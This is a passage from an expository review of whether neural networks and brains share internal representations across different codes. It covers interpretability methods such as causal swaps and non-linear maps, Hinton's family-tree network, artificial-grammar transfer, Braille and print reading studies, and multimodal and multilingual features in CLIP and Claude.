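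*Parasite Features* then describes a case in which both directions are active in normal use. An English model makes verbs agree with the number of the subject, so "keys" leads to "are". An extra unit records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. An experimenter who swaps states along a diagonal between this unit and the direction for number can change the verb by replacing a male subject's state with a female subject's. Gender then appears to control the verb, although it has no such effect in the model. The paper reports spurious features of this kind in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High accuracy under swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

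### Newman's problem with arbitrary maps

The difficulty becomes much worse if the experimenter can use any one-to-one map in place of the rotation *R*. Suppose a network gives the right next letter for 26 letters in two codes, and its 52 signals have 52 different vectors. The experimenter can define a map that sends each vector to a pair giving its letter and code, so that the vector for a Morse K goes to (K, Morse) and the vector for a semaphore L goes to (L, semaphore). Replacing K with L in the first pair gives (L, Morse), which maps back to the vector for a Morse L, so the network answers M.

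The swap succeeds for every pair of signals, even if the codes have separate clusters. Only the map connects the two L's, and the experimenter wrote it from the labels. Newman's proof likewise used an arbitrary matching to define the relation it required. Here the matching defines an operation on the network's states, and the network passes the causal test because the experimenter built the operation to pass it.

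Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general theorem of this kind. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under the following assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite;
- every layer gives different inputs different vectors;
- in every layer, some vector produces each possible answer;
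- the order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from examples. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network. For the task of naming a recipient, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with an algorithm for the task. They also aligned the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task. Rotations gave nearly perfect alignment only in models that had learned the task, and this alignment broadly followed the models' performance during training.

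### Which maps to allow

Experimenters have to specify which maps between a network and an algorithm count, just as Newman's opponents had to specify which relations count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines implementation as relative to a class of permitted maps.

Linear maps are the most common restriction. They suit networks that store each variable in its own set of directions, but small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model, while *Parasite Features* refers to growing evidence for non-linear storage in neural networks. Linearity is also a weak restriction when the alphabet is small, because a rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 adjustable angles and two codes provide only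 52 clusters to constrain them. Geiger and colleagues saw a similar effect in untrained networks. The search did no better than guessing when the networks were small, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

Another option is to report accuracy together with the map's complexity, as Voita and Titov did for probes by counting bits. Sutter and colleagues doubt there is a principled way to trade one off against the other, and recommend deciding case by case.

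They also found that maps learned with one set of names failed on test sentences with different names. With letters, the experimenter can leave out a whole code or some of the letters when learning a component. A component learned only in Morse can't have been fitted to semaphore, so if it also works in semaphore, the map's freedom is a less likely explanation. Leaving out letters is a stricter test, as it was for probes. A component learned from 20 letters should also work for the other six if the letters lie in a row, but normally not if each letter has its own axis.

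## Small networks trained on one structure in two vocabularies

Researchers use probes and swaps to study networks that are already trained. Training a small network from scratch also lets them control what it learns. They can teach it the same relations twice, using two sets of names that have no surface features in common. If the network then uses the same internal states for both sets, the shared relations are the most likely reason.

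### Two families with the same relations

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. In the English family, Arthur is the son of Christopher and Penelope and the husband of Margaret. Emilio, in the same position in the Italian family, is the son of Roberto and Maria and the husband of Gina. Twelve relations, from father and mother to nephew and niece, give 52 facts about each family. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

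The network receives a person and a relation and must output everyone who has that relation to the person. It has 24 input units for people and 12 for relations, with exactly one unit on in each group. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relation units feed another six. Both sets of hidden units feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. Because each person has a separate input unit, every pair of people is equally similar at the input. This avoids the difficulty with semaphore, where the arm positions already follow the alphabet. The families use the same relation names but have no personal names in common.

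Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and after 1,500 passes it answered all 100 correctly. He looked at the weights from the 24 person units to their six hidden units. One hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the six ignored nationality, so Arthur and Emilio had very similar activation vectors. None of the units encoded a person's sex, probably because each relation word already determines the sex of the answer.

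This is close to the two parallel rows described for letters. The network could not merge the families completely and still answer correctly, because Arthur's father is Christopher and not Roberto, so it has to represent nationality somewhere. A network that only names letters does not need to represent which code each letter is in.

### What common labels do

Shared labels can also bring items together without relational information. In the early 1990s, Stevan Harnad, Stephen Hanson and Joseph Lubin trained small networks to sort lines by length, using six different input encodings. Learning the categories moved lines of the same category closer together in the hidden layer and lines of different categories further apart.

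The usual measure of error, −log *p*, helps explain this. If *h* is the last hidden vector for a signal, the change to *h* that would reduce the error fastest points in the direction

*w*ᵧ − Σ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ holds the output weights for letter *k*, *p*ₖ is the probability the network gives that letter, and *y* is the right answer. Early in training, when all letters get about the same probability, this direction is nearly the same for a Morse K and a flag K, but different for an M. Training changes weights and not vectors, so the vectors won't move in exactly this direction, but a common label does tend to pull the two K's together. The pull fades as the probability of K approaches 1.

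Hinton's families share no labels for people. Arthur and Emilio have the same place in their families' relations, but they have separate output units and are never right answers to the same question. Shared labels therefore can't explain why their vectors are similar, so the doubt about Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks doesn't apply here.

### Facts left out of training

Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had left out of training. He trained it twice, from different random weights, and it got all four right the first time and three the second. A network that simply associated inputs with outputs would have done badly, because in training the person in each question had appeared with wrong answers but never with the right one. In every test, the right answer's counterpart in the other family also became slightly active, which suggests that the network represented both families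 with some of the same units.

Four facts are very few, and a network could get them right without using the other family. Suppose the missing fact is that Emilio's father is Roberto. If the network has learned from other Italian facts that a father is a man one generation older in the same branch, only Roberto fits. *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy* (Melz, 1992) makes this point about Alfonso's sister, and adds that failure would be more informative than success, since a network that can't recover the missing facts is certainly not using the other family.

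Melz trained Hinton's network on all 52 English facts and all but four of the Italian ones. The network recovered none of the missing four without weight decay and three with it. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so only weights that help reduce the error stay large. Hinton had also used it, to make the weights easier to interpret, so his good results may have depended on it.

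Melz's explanation is that, without weight decay, the network developed many different internal states for the same answer, depending on the question. Decay brought these states together. Decay also favours sharing hidden units between families. Suppose Arthur and Emilio each need an incoming weight of size *a* to a hidden unit, and that unit needs an outgoing weight of size *b*. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2*a*² + 2*b*² if each man has his own unit, but only 2*a*² + *b*² if they share one.

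In another version, Melz imposed the sharing. A separate program compared the two sets of facts to work out who corresponded to whom. Melz then kept the weights for each pair of counterparts equal, except those of one hidden unit that marked the family. With this constraint, the network recovered all four missing facts. When weight decay was added, it recovered nearly all the missing facts even with half of the Italian facts missing. Weight decay alone also helped, but less as more facts were missing. Sharing therefore helps the network recover missing facts, but ordinary training only partly produces it.

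Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, agree that the 1986 network was limited. They report that it typically made one or two errors with four facts missing and had problems when more were missing. They also point out that it could represent the same person differently in a question and in an answer.

### Relations as operations

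Their own method uses one vector for each person in both positions and represents each relation as a matrix. Multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "aunt" should give a point close to Margaret and Jennifer. Simply minimising the distance to the right answers would fail, because the program could shrink every vector to zero. For a fact with person *a*, relation *R* and answer *b*, it instead maximises

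log [exp(−|*Ra* − *b*|²) / Σ exp(−|*Ra* − *v*|²)],

where the sum runs over the vectors *v* of all the people. This brings *Ra* close to the right person and keeps it away from the others. With vectors of only three numbers, the method got everything right when 12 of the 112 facts were missing. (The total is higher than Hinton's because Colin's two aunts count as two facts.) It even named both aunts when training had included neither.

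After training, the two families lay on opposite sides of the origin, so that if Arthur's vector is *a*, Emilio's is roughly −*a*. Since *R*(−*a*) = −*Ra*, any matrix that maps Arthur to his father also maps Emilio to his. The families therefore share every operation, even though their clusters are separate. A linear probe for generation trained on one family would put the other's generations in reverse order, as with the reversed row of flags.

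Paccanaro and Hinton also tested their method on a problem that closely resembles counting along a circular alphabet. The items were the numbers 0 to 9, with 0 following 9, and the operations added or subtracted up to 4. After training on 70 of the 90 facts, the method got all 90 right. It had placed the numbers on a circle and represented each operation as a rotation.

In the program's solution, adding 1 was a rotation by about 108 degrees, so the neighbours of 1 on the circle were 4 and 8. A rotation by 36 degrees would have put the numbers round the circle in order. The correlation between distances on this circle and the number of steps between the numbers is about −0.19. The program had learned every operation perfectly, but an experimenter who compared the distances with numerical order would conclude that it had not learned the order.

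### How an overlap arises

It isn't obvious why training should give similar states to counterparts in two vocabularies if they never occur together. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2017), Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland traced how this happens in a tiny network that learned which letters can come before R and L at the start of a word. R can follow P or D, and L can follow P or S. The Greek letters ρ and λ had the same pattern with π, δ and σ. The two alphabets had separate inputs and outputs but shared four hidden units.

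The network first learned how common each output was, and then which outputs belonged to which alphabet. At that stage, its values for D and S were still the same whether the input was R or L. Suppose one hidden unit's random starting weights make it respond positively to R and ρ and negatively to L and λ. For R, the value for D is too low, so training raises the weight from this unit to D. For L, the value for D is too high, but the unit's response is negative, so training again raises the weight. The same argument applies to δ. The unit comes to carry the difference between R and L in both alphabets because this reduces the error in both.

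About 75% of the networks still had this sharing at the end of training. They produced the same pattern on both sets of outputs and pushed the wrong alphabet's values below zero, where the output function replaced them with zero. A network without this function lost the sharing as it approached a perfect solution. Networks could also pair R with λ instead of ρ. Swapping ρ with λ and δ with σ leaves the Greek pattern unchanged, so training favours neither pairing.

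Lampinen and colleagues also repeated Hinton's experiment with separate inputs for the English and Italian relation words. This removes the last common element and creates a symmetry. If one family tree is flipped from left to right and everyone's sex is exchanged, it still matches the other tree, with "father" now corresponding to "mother". In all 100 networks, some components of the weights matched across the families more closely than 95% of random pairings would, under the original matching, the flipped one or, often, both. These tests show that the weights were similar, but the researchers didn't test whether the sharing helped with missing facts.

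### Reusing the inner weights

Another way to test sharing is to keep the inner weights of a trained network and see whether they help with a new task. In *A Connectionist Implementation of Identical Elements*, Munro and Bao (2005) trained networks with two hidden layers of 16 units each to classify points as inside or outside a shape. They trained networks for a square and a triangle together, with shared weights between the hidden layers and separate input and output weights. They then copied the shared weights into a network for a third shape and kept them fixed.

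This network learned faster than one that started from random weights or one that received inner weights trained on a single shape. On a harder version with ring-shaped regions, the transferred weights also sped up learning at first but limited the network's final accuracy. The tasks use shapes in the same square, not two vocabularies. Munro and Bao also didn't try weights from an unrelated task, so some of the gain could come from starting with weights that are already trained, whatever they were trained for.

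Phillips (1998), in *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans*, is more sceptical. He considers a task with four nonsense words at the corners of a square and two shapes that stand for moving horizontally or vertically. Given a word and a shape, people have to name the word at the other end of the move. Each version of the task uses new words and shapes. By the fourth version, people got six of the eight answers right, which is the best possible score because the first two answers are needed to find out where the words are.

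A network that shared its inner weights between versions showed no transfer. Shared weights can store a structure, but they don't give the network a quick way to fit new names to it. Phillips's analysis found many settings of the new weights that fitted the training examples but gave wrong answers to the rest. This is partly because the network learns a word's input and output weights separately, so recognising the word in a question doesn't help it to give the word as an answer. The network also can't use elimination. People who have placed three words know where the fourth must go, but the network's weights for a word don't change until that word appears. Phillips argues that a network could reach the human score if its connections worked in both directions and it allowed only one word per corner.

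### Judging sequences in a new medium

Psychologists have used artificial grammars to study how people fit new symbols to a known structure. In a re-evaluation of this research, Redington and Chater describe the usual kind of grammar as a diagram of points with lettered arrows between them. Following the arrows from the start to an exit produces a grammatical sequence, such as VTTVM. People who have memorised some of these sequences can tell new grammatical sequences from ungrammatical ones better than chance, even though they can explain little of what they know. They still do better than chance if the letters change between learning and test.

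*The transfer of implicit knowledge across domains* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995) also changed the medium. In one experiment, people learned either letter sequences or melodies, with each of five letters corresponding to a tone, and then judged sequences of both kinds. Nobody told them which tone matched which letter or whether their answers were right. In another, people saw sequences of unfamiliar graphic symbols and then judged written sequences of nonsense syllables. They were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 49.4% for controls and 70.7% for people who saw and then judged graphic symbols. About 71% of the advantage over controls therefore remained when the medium changed.

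In other experiments, less of the learning carried over. Dienes and Altmann, in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, compared an obvious matching, between colours and their names, with an arbitrary one, between colours and letters. The grammars and procedure were nearly the same, and chance was 50%. People scored 63% after the obvious change and 67% without a change. After the arbitrary change they scored only 55% to 58%, against 73% to 75% without it. People lost about a quarter of their advantage over chance even when the matching was obvious, so some of what they had learned was tied to the original medium. With the arbitrary matching, they lost nearly three quarters. The two experiments used different volunteers, but finding the matching seems to account for much of the loss.

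### A network that relearns only the names

Dienes and colleagues modelled this with a simple recurrent network, which predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the current symbol and its own previous state. For the symbol *x*ₜ at step *t*, and leaving out constants, the model computes roughly

*g*ₜ = *f*(*Mx*ₜ), *h*ₜ = *f*(*Cg*ₜ + *Rh*ₜ₋₁), prediction = *f*(*Nh*ₜ).

Each medium has its own input weights *M* and output weights *N*. The core weights *C* and *R* are common to both media.

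1. The network trains on grammatical sequences of syllables, predicting each syllable from those before it. All the weights for syllables change, including the core.
2. The experimenters freeze the core and give the input and output weights for graphic symbols random values.
3. The network receives the first symbol of a test sequence and tries to predict the second. The error changes only the new input and output weights.
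4. It continues to the end of the sequence and goes through it several times before moving on to the next one.
5. If it predicts the symbols well on the last pass, it classifies the sequence as grammatical.

The network gets no feedback on its classifications, and the ungrammatical test sequences can disrupt a partly learned matching. It still learned part of the right matching over the first dozen or so sequences. Its accuracy was up to ten percentage points higher than that of networks whose core had trained on a different grammar. This control, which Munro and Bao's experiment lacked, rules out the possibility that any trained core would have done as well. Like people, the network reached about 70% of the transfer that its performance without a change of medium would allow.

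The only link between the new symbols and the old ones is which symbols follow which. However, the experimenters built the network so that both vocabularies had to use the same core. The result shows that a network can fit new symbols to a structure it already has, but not that it would keep one core for both vocabularies without that constraint.

### Repetitions and fragments

Transfer may involve much less than a grammar. Lee Brooks and John Vokey argued in 1991 that people may compare a new sequence with one they remember. For example, VTTVM has the same pattern of repetitions as red, blue, blue, red, green, so someone who remembers the letters could accept the colours without knowing any rules, or even which colour corresponds to which letter.

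Sequences without repeated symbols can test this explanation. Any two of the same length have the same pattern of repetitions, so that pattern can't be used to tell which is grammatical. In one experiment by Dienes and colleagues, people who had learned syllables judged graphic-symbol sequences without repetitions as accurately as those with them, and so did the network. The people must have worked out at least part of the matching between syllables and symbols, although they did no better than chance when asked what it was. Repetitions therefore can't be the whole explanation, though they may still help with other sequences.

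Redington and Chater's alternative is harder to exclude. As Dienes and Altmann summarise it, people could memorise fragments of the training sequences and then work like codebreakers, comparing the fragments with the test sequences and combining clues from several of them. People might also notice regularities in the test sequences. Dienes and Altmann controlled for this second possibility by training half their volunteers on one grammar and half on another, then giving everyone the same test. Half the test sequences followed one grammar and half followed the other, so average scores above 50% had to come from training.

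Their confidence ratings are also evidence against deliberate codebreaking. After the change between letters and colours, people were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and they were right 60% to 63% of the time when they believed they were guessing. But an unconscious process that matched fragments could produce the same results. The recurrent network may be such a process, since Dienes and colleagues explain its knowledge as sensitivity to statistical structure. *Mapping across domains without feedback*, a fuller account of the model by Dienes, Altmann and Gao, reports that the network responds both to whether a sequence is grammatical and to how similar it is to the training sequences.

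Even fragments of a grammar describe relations between symbols. The rule that T can follow V concerns the roles of the two letters, so it still holds when colours or tones replace them. But a list of permitted pairs is a much smaller structure than a grammar, which can also restrict what happens several steps later. To test whether the larger structure transfers, an experimenter would need ungrammatical sequences made entirely of permitted pairs.

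## Print and Braille in readers' brains and in a trained network

Some people can read thousands of real words in both print and Braille, two codes that look almost nothing alike, whereas volunteers who learn an artificial grammar know only a few invented sequences. Braille letters are raised dots meant for the finger, but sighted teachers of blind students often read them by eye. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* mentions teachers who could read Braille upside down, because that was how they usually saw their students' work.

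A Braille letter is a pattern of dots in six possible positions, arranged in two columns of three. K has dots at the top and bottom of the left column, so it differs from A and L by one dot each but from J by five. *Universal Visual Features Might Be Necessary for Fluent Reading* contrasts Braille with all "natural" scripts, which consist of lines, curves and the corners where lines meet. Someone who reads print and Braille by eye sees both scripts, and the words and their pronunciation are the same, so only the shapes differ. This makes the comparison a much closer parallel to semaphore and signal flags than one between sight and touch would be.

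### Decoding within and across scripts

Cerpelloni, Van Audenhaege and colleagues (2024), in *How learning to read visual Braille co-opts the reading brain*, scanned six sighted women who read Braille by eye and 12 people who had never learned it. The Braille readers had about five years of experience on average, but read aloud at only 12 words a minute when tested.

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The values of a region's voxels form a list of numbers that researchers can treat like an activation vector. While in the scanner, people saw four kinds of six-character strings:

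- French words;
- pseudowords, which are pronounceable but not in the dictionary;
- strings of consonants that rarely occur together;
- fake script, which had the lines of printed letters rearranged or the dots of Braille scrambled.

The first three kinds contained the same strings in print and in Braille. People only had to press a button when a string was repeated, so those who couldn't read Braille could do the task too.

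The researchers trained classifiers on brain activity to tell two kinds of string apart, such as words and consonant strings, with chance accuracy at 50%. The visual word form area, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, responds strongly to written words. There, classifiers averaged 72% accuracy for print over all six pairs in both groups. For Braille, they averaged 67% in experts but 51% in people who couldn't read it. Both groups saw the same dots, so the dots alone can't explain the experts' result. In the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, classifiers beat chance for Braille even in people who couldn't read it, so some of the information there must concern the dots themselves.

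The next analysis was cross-code decoding, in which classifiers were trained on one script and tested on the other. It included only the experts.

| Region | Accuracy across scripts | Better than guessing? | Worse than within scripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 49% | No | Yes |
| Left lateral occipital area | 59% | No | Borderline |
| Right lateral occipital area | 58% | No | Yes |
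| Visual word form area | 54% | No | Yes |
| Left posterior temporal area | 66% | Yes | Yes |

The lateral occipital areas respond to the shapes of objects. The left posterior temporal area, which is further along the path, belongs to the brain's language network. Cerpelloni and colleagues conclude that the visual regions represent each script separately, while representations in the posterior temporal area are partly independent of the script.

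Classifiers failed to transfer between print and Braille in the visual word form area, even though its distances looked similar for the two scripts. How easily each pair could be told apart in experts reading Braille correlated at 0.58 with the same measure in non-experts reading print. If the scripts had parallel arrangements, a classifier would transfer between them, so the arrangements may be similar but point in different directions, which comparing distances can't detect. But each distance matrix contained only six different numbers, and the match may mean little more than that words and pseudowords are hard to tell apart in any script a person can read.

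The contrast between regions is also less secure than it looks. The researchers could locate a posterior temporal area in only five experts, and with so few people, accuracies of 59% and 66% could easily reflect the same ability to transfer. They accept that a larger study might find weak transfer in the visual word form area, but put more weight on that area's significant drop in accuracy from within scripts to across scripts. However, the drop was also significant in the posterior temporal area, where they infer sharing, so it is evidence that sharing is incomplete rather than absent.

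### What the posterior temporal area shares

The classifiers identified types of string, not individual words or letters. In the posterior temporal area, transfer accuracy was highest for words against consonant strings (78%) and consonant strings against fake script (75%). It was 68% for pseudowords against either consonant strings or fake script, and 58% for words against pseudowords, just short of significance. Accuracy was only 52% for words against fake script, which is odd because these two types differ most.

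A region that only distinguished pronounceable strings from unpronounceable ones could produce some of these results. The researchers suggest that the area's role in processing speech sounds could explain why its distances didn't fit their model of linguistic properties. Sound is a third code for the same words, and expert readers may convert both print and Braille into sound.

Telling the pseudowords from the consonant strings involves relations between letters, since the pseudowords contain common letter combinations and the consonant strings contain rare ones. But it only requires detecting whether a whole string resembles French, not a state for K that print and Braille share or any information about K's relations to other letters. To test whether print and Braille share representations of individual words, researchers would have to train a classifier to tell printed words apart and then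 test it on the same words in Braille.

### Networks that read two scripts

A network that learns to read two scripts uses many of the same units for both. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) took image networks already trained to recognise objects and trained them to recognise written words as well. Networks that learned English and French used almost the same word-selective units for both languages, as expected given their shared alphabet. In networks that learned English and Chinese, 84% of the units selective for English words also responded to Chinese, and 75% of those selective for Chinese words also responded to English.

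A unit that responds to both scripts can represent different things in each. In the networks where nearly all the word-selective units overlapped, a classifier could still distinguish English from French. The words of the two languages had separate output units, so training didn't favor similar vectors for an English word and its translation.

In *Computational models of vision do not explain the effect of expertise*, Cerpelloni, Collignon and Op de Beeck (2025) taught five copies of AlexNet, an image network already trained on photographs of objects, to name 1,000 Dutch words in four printed fonts. They then added the same words in Braille and kept the same output units, so a printed word and its Braille version had the same correct answer.

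The researchers tested these networks with the same four kinds of string as in the fMRI study. For each layer, they calculated

clustering = (*B* − *W*) / *M*,

where *B* is the average distance between strings of different kinds, *W* the average distance between strings of the same kind, and *M* the average of all these distances. If training on Braille had the same effect as in people, Braille strings should form clearer clusters afterwards. Averaged over the layers, clustering for Braille was about the same whether or not a network had learned Braille (*p* = 0.8). The effect of training did depend on the layer (*p* < 0.001), with differences in the last convolutional layer and the last fully connected one. The researchers call the result preliminary, and suggest that people differ from the networks because reading also involves the brain's language regions.

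### The fuller analysis

Cerpelloni's doctoral thesis, *Connecting the dots* (2025), reports a larger version of the experiment that adds a second kind of network, CORnet Z, whose layers loosely correspond to stages of the visual system. The comparison networks received the same amount of extra training but only on print. The average effect of learning Braille was again not significant (*p* = 0.12 for AlexNet, *p* = 0.23 for CORnet Z).

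These averages combine print and Braille, but learning Braille should mainly change how a network represents Braille. The effect of training did differ between the scripts in both kinds of network (*p* < 0.001). In the later layers of CORnet Z, Braille strings formed clearer clusters after Braille training, which Cerpelloni suggests may correspond to what happens in the visual word form area. In the last layers of AlexNet, the effect was reversed, with higher scores in networks that had never seen Braille.

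Cerpelloni attributes the AlexNet result to the measure. If strings of the same kind are 1 apart, strings of different kinds are 3 apart and the overall average is 2.5, the score is 0.8. If every distance shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the score is still 0.8, although the network now barely distinguishes the strings. A high score can therefore come from a network that represents all Braille as nearly the same. The two experiments show that whether a visual network reproduces the effect of learning Braille depends on the network and the layer. They don't justify the conclusion that visual networks fail to reproduce it.

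The thesis also compared real Braille with "Line Braille", in which lines join the dots of each letter. In an AlexNet trained only on photographs, the representations of Line Braille letters were closer to those of printed letters than to those of Braille letters, despite having the same layout as Braille. When AlexNet, already trained on print, began to learn a second script, its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points with Braille and by 14 with Line Braille before recovering. Only a fifth of the training images were in the new script. If the test images had the same mix, errors on Braille could explain at most 20 of the 41 points, so the network must also have begun to misread print, and the scripts must have competed for some of the same weights. People who learned either Braille or Line Braille in four online sessions did about equally well.

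These analyses measured how strings clustered by kind within each script. None compared a printed word with the same word in Braille, and the thesis leaves comparisons across scripts to future work. The shared output units would tend to make the networks represent the two forms of a word similarly in the late layers. An easy way to check this with the existing networks would be to train a probe on the printed words and apply it to the Braille ones.

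### From brains to networks

Brain recordings can show that a system can read two codes without merging them at an early stage, but they don't establish that an artificial network will do the same. The experts in the fMRI study had read print for decades before they learned Braille, and they could connect both to speech. AlexNet had no spoken language, and its only task with a word was to choose one of 1,000 outputs.

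Researchers can also measure and manipulate an artificial network much more precisely than a brain. In the fMRI study, each voxel was 2.6 mm wide and contained hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. If different neurons in the same voxels respond to print and Braille, the responses to the two scripts can look more alike than they are. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit separately and swap part of the network's state between two inputs. *Touch to text* (Teng, Cichy and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of blind readers impaired their recognition of Braille letters but not their basic sense of touch. This is good evidence that blind readers use that region to recognize Braille, but it doesn't show what the region's states represent.

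### One Braille letter under two hands

Studies of single letters come closer to the case of K. In *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations in the visually deprived brain*, 15 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood felt eight Braille letters with their left or right index finger during fMRI. The researchers trained classifiers on one hand and tested them on the other. This worked in the early visual cortex, the lateral occipital complex, the visual word form area and the insula, but not in the areas that first process touch. In electrical recordings from 11 people, classifiers could identify letters within one hand after about 62 milliseconds and across hands after about 184.

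Changing hands doesn't change the code, because the pattern of dots is the same under both fingers. Classifiers could therefore transfer between hands even in a brain region that represents only the dot pattern and not the letter. In the regions where they did transfer, the distances between letters also matched blind people's ratings of how similar the letters were, but people could have rated how the dots felt. A reviewer also pointed out that the study had no sighted group for comparison.

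*Time-resolved EEG decoding of neural text representations during naturalistic braille reading* reports that classifiers could identify which Braille letter a person was touching, with a peak accuracy of about 59% in blind readers and 55% in sighted controls. Much of the signal may therefore reflect touch alone.

Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same region. The brain usually responds less to something it has just perceived, so a region's weaker response to a repeated letter suggests that it represents that letter. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* found this effect for Braille letters in the parietal cortex and the lateral occipital complex, but not in the visual word form area, where the classifiers had transferred between hands.

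### Abstract letter identity

Upper and lower case are a more familiar example of two forms for one letter. Rothlein and Rapp (2013) explain in *The similarity structure of distributed neural responses reveals the multiple representations of letters* that most theories of reading and spelling assume separate representations of a letter's shape, its spoken name and the movements for writing it, along with an abstract one that connects them. They tested for each type of representation by comparing the distances it predicts between letters with the distances between patterns of brain activity.

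The method works because each kind of representation predicts different similarities between letters. C is close to O and far from K in shape, while B is close to D in spoken name because the names rhyme. "a" and "A" have the same abstract identity even though they look different. In his dissertation, Rothlein reports a region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, where "a", "A" and the letter's spoken name share one representation. This is stronger evidence of a shared letter representation than transfer between hands, because a spoken name has no visual shape.

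In *Letter representations in writing*, people wrote a letter by hand three times, then wrote either a different letter, as from "t" to "P", or the same letter in a different case or shape, as from "q" to "Q". Of eight regions involved in writing letters, only one, also in the left fusiform gyrus, responded more strongly when the letter's identity changed than when only its case or shape did.

The simplest model of abstract letter identity predicts zero distance between two forms of the same letter and an equal distance between any two different letters. In this arrangement, the forms of each letter share a cluster and all the clusters are equally far apart, so even a perfect fit would be evidence that the forms share a letter identity, but not that they share a structural role.

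### Evidence for letter roles

Artificial networks trained to read can represent one structural role, a letter's position within its word. In the networks that Agrawal and Dehaene trained on French, 83% of the letter-selective units they examined in the second-to-last layer responded to their preferred letter only at a certain place in a word, such as second from the start, regardless of where the word appeared in the image. The analysis covered only one script.

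The closest result from the brain concerns which letters occur together. Teng and colleagues recorded the brain's magnetic fields while 12 blind people touched ten consonants in Braille and 13 sighted people saw the same consonants in print. They compared the distances between brain responses with a model of the signal's surface features and a table of how often each pair of letters occurs together in text. In blind readers, the responses matched the model of touch first and the table of letter pairs later. The letters appeared one at a time, so neighbouring letters in the experiment can't explain the match with the table.

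The match could still have come from letter frequency. Two common consonants often occur together partly because both are common, so a brain that merely responded similarly to all familiar letters would match the table to some extent. Correcting for each letter's frequency, as pointwise mutual information does, would help separate these explanations.

Sighted readers' responses matched a model of visual features, but Teng and colleagues found no significant match with the table of letter pairs. That result is hard to reconcile with an earlier conference abstract, *Distinct tactile and visual brain responses to alphabetic letters* (2024), which described the two groups' responses as converging on shared higher-level representations. Even a match in both groups would not have shown whether one brain uses the same relations for two codes, because the blind participants had never seen print and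 the sighted ones couldn't read Braille by eye.

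## Shared representations in language and vision models

A large language or vision model uses one set of weights to process many languages, scripts and kinds of input, so experimenters can look for shared representations without comparing two groups of readers. Most experiments test whether different forms of the same thing produce the same internal states. A few test structural roles more directly, by putting familiar words in new positions in a structure or by putting arbitrary words into the same pattern.

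### Units that respond to a thing and its name

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has two networks called encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that turns text into vectors. Training makes the vectors of matching images and captions more similar than those of mismatched ones. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and found units that respond to one subject in several forms. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

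The encoder receives both the words and the drawings as pixels, so they are two visual codes, like semaphore and signal flags. A printed word looks nothing like a masked man, so a unit that responds to both can't be detecting a single shape. The encoder probably learned the connection from captions, much as a network learns to represent two forms of a letter similarly when they share a label.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that 76% of 50 sampled units were interpretable, but some of the units it describes are less abstract than others. Some respond to spelling. A detector for "-ing" seems to respond more strongly to a string when fewer letters would have to change to make it "-ing". Other units respond to things associated with their main subject. The unit for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to pictures of breakfast.

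A network may have a shared representation of a concept without having a single unit for it. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco unit. The information may be spread over many units.

Writing on a picture can also change CLIP's answer. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. This shows that written words influence the classification, but not that they do so through the multimodal units. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports more direct evidence from another kind of model, a language model that receives images, in which changing the activity of such units can remove a concept from the model's captions.

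### Features that several languages share

More recently, researchers have looked for features, which are directions or artificial units that respond to one recognisable thing more cleanly than a network's own units do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for part of the model's computation. The replacement has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.

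Researchers gave a language model three prompts, in English, French and Chinese, that asked for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features they judged to be multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three of the simplified diagrams that show which features most influenced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested sharing on a wider range of texts. They recorded the set of features that were active anywhere in a paragraph, did the same for its translation, and calculated

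overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

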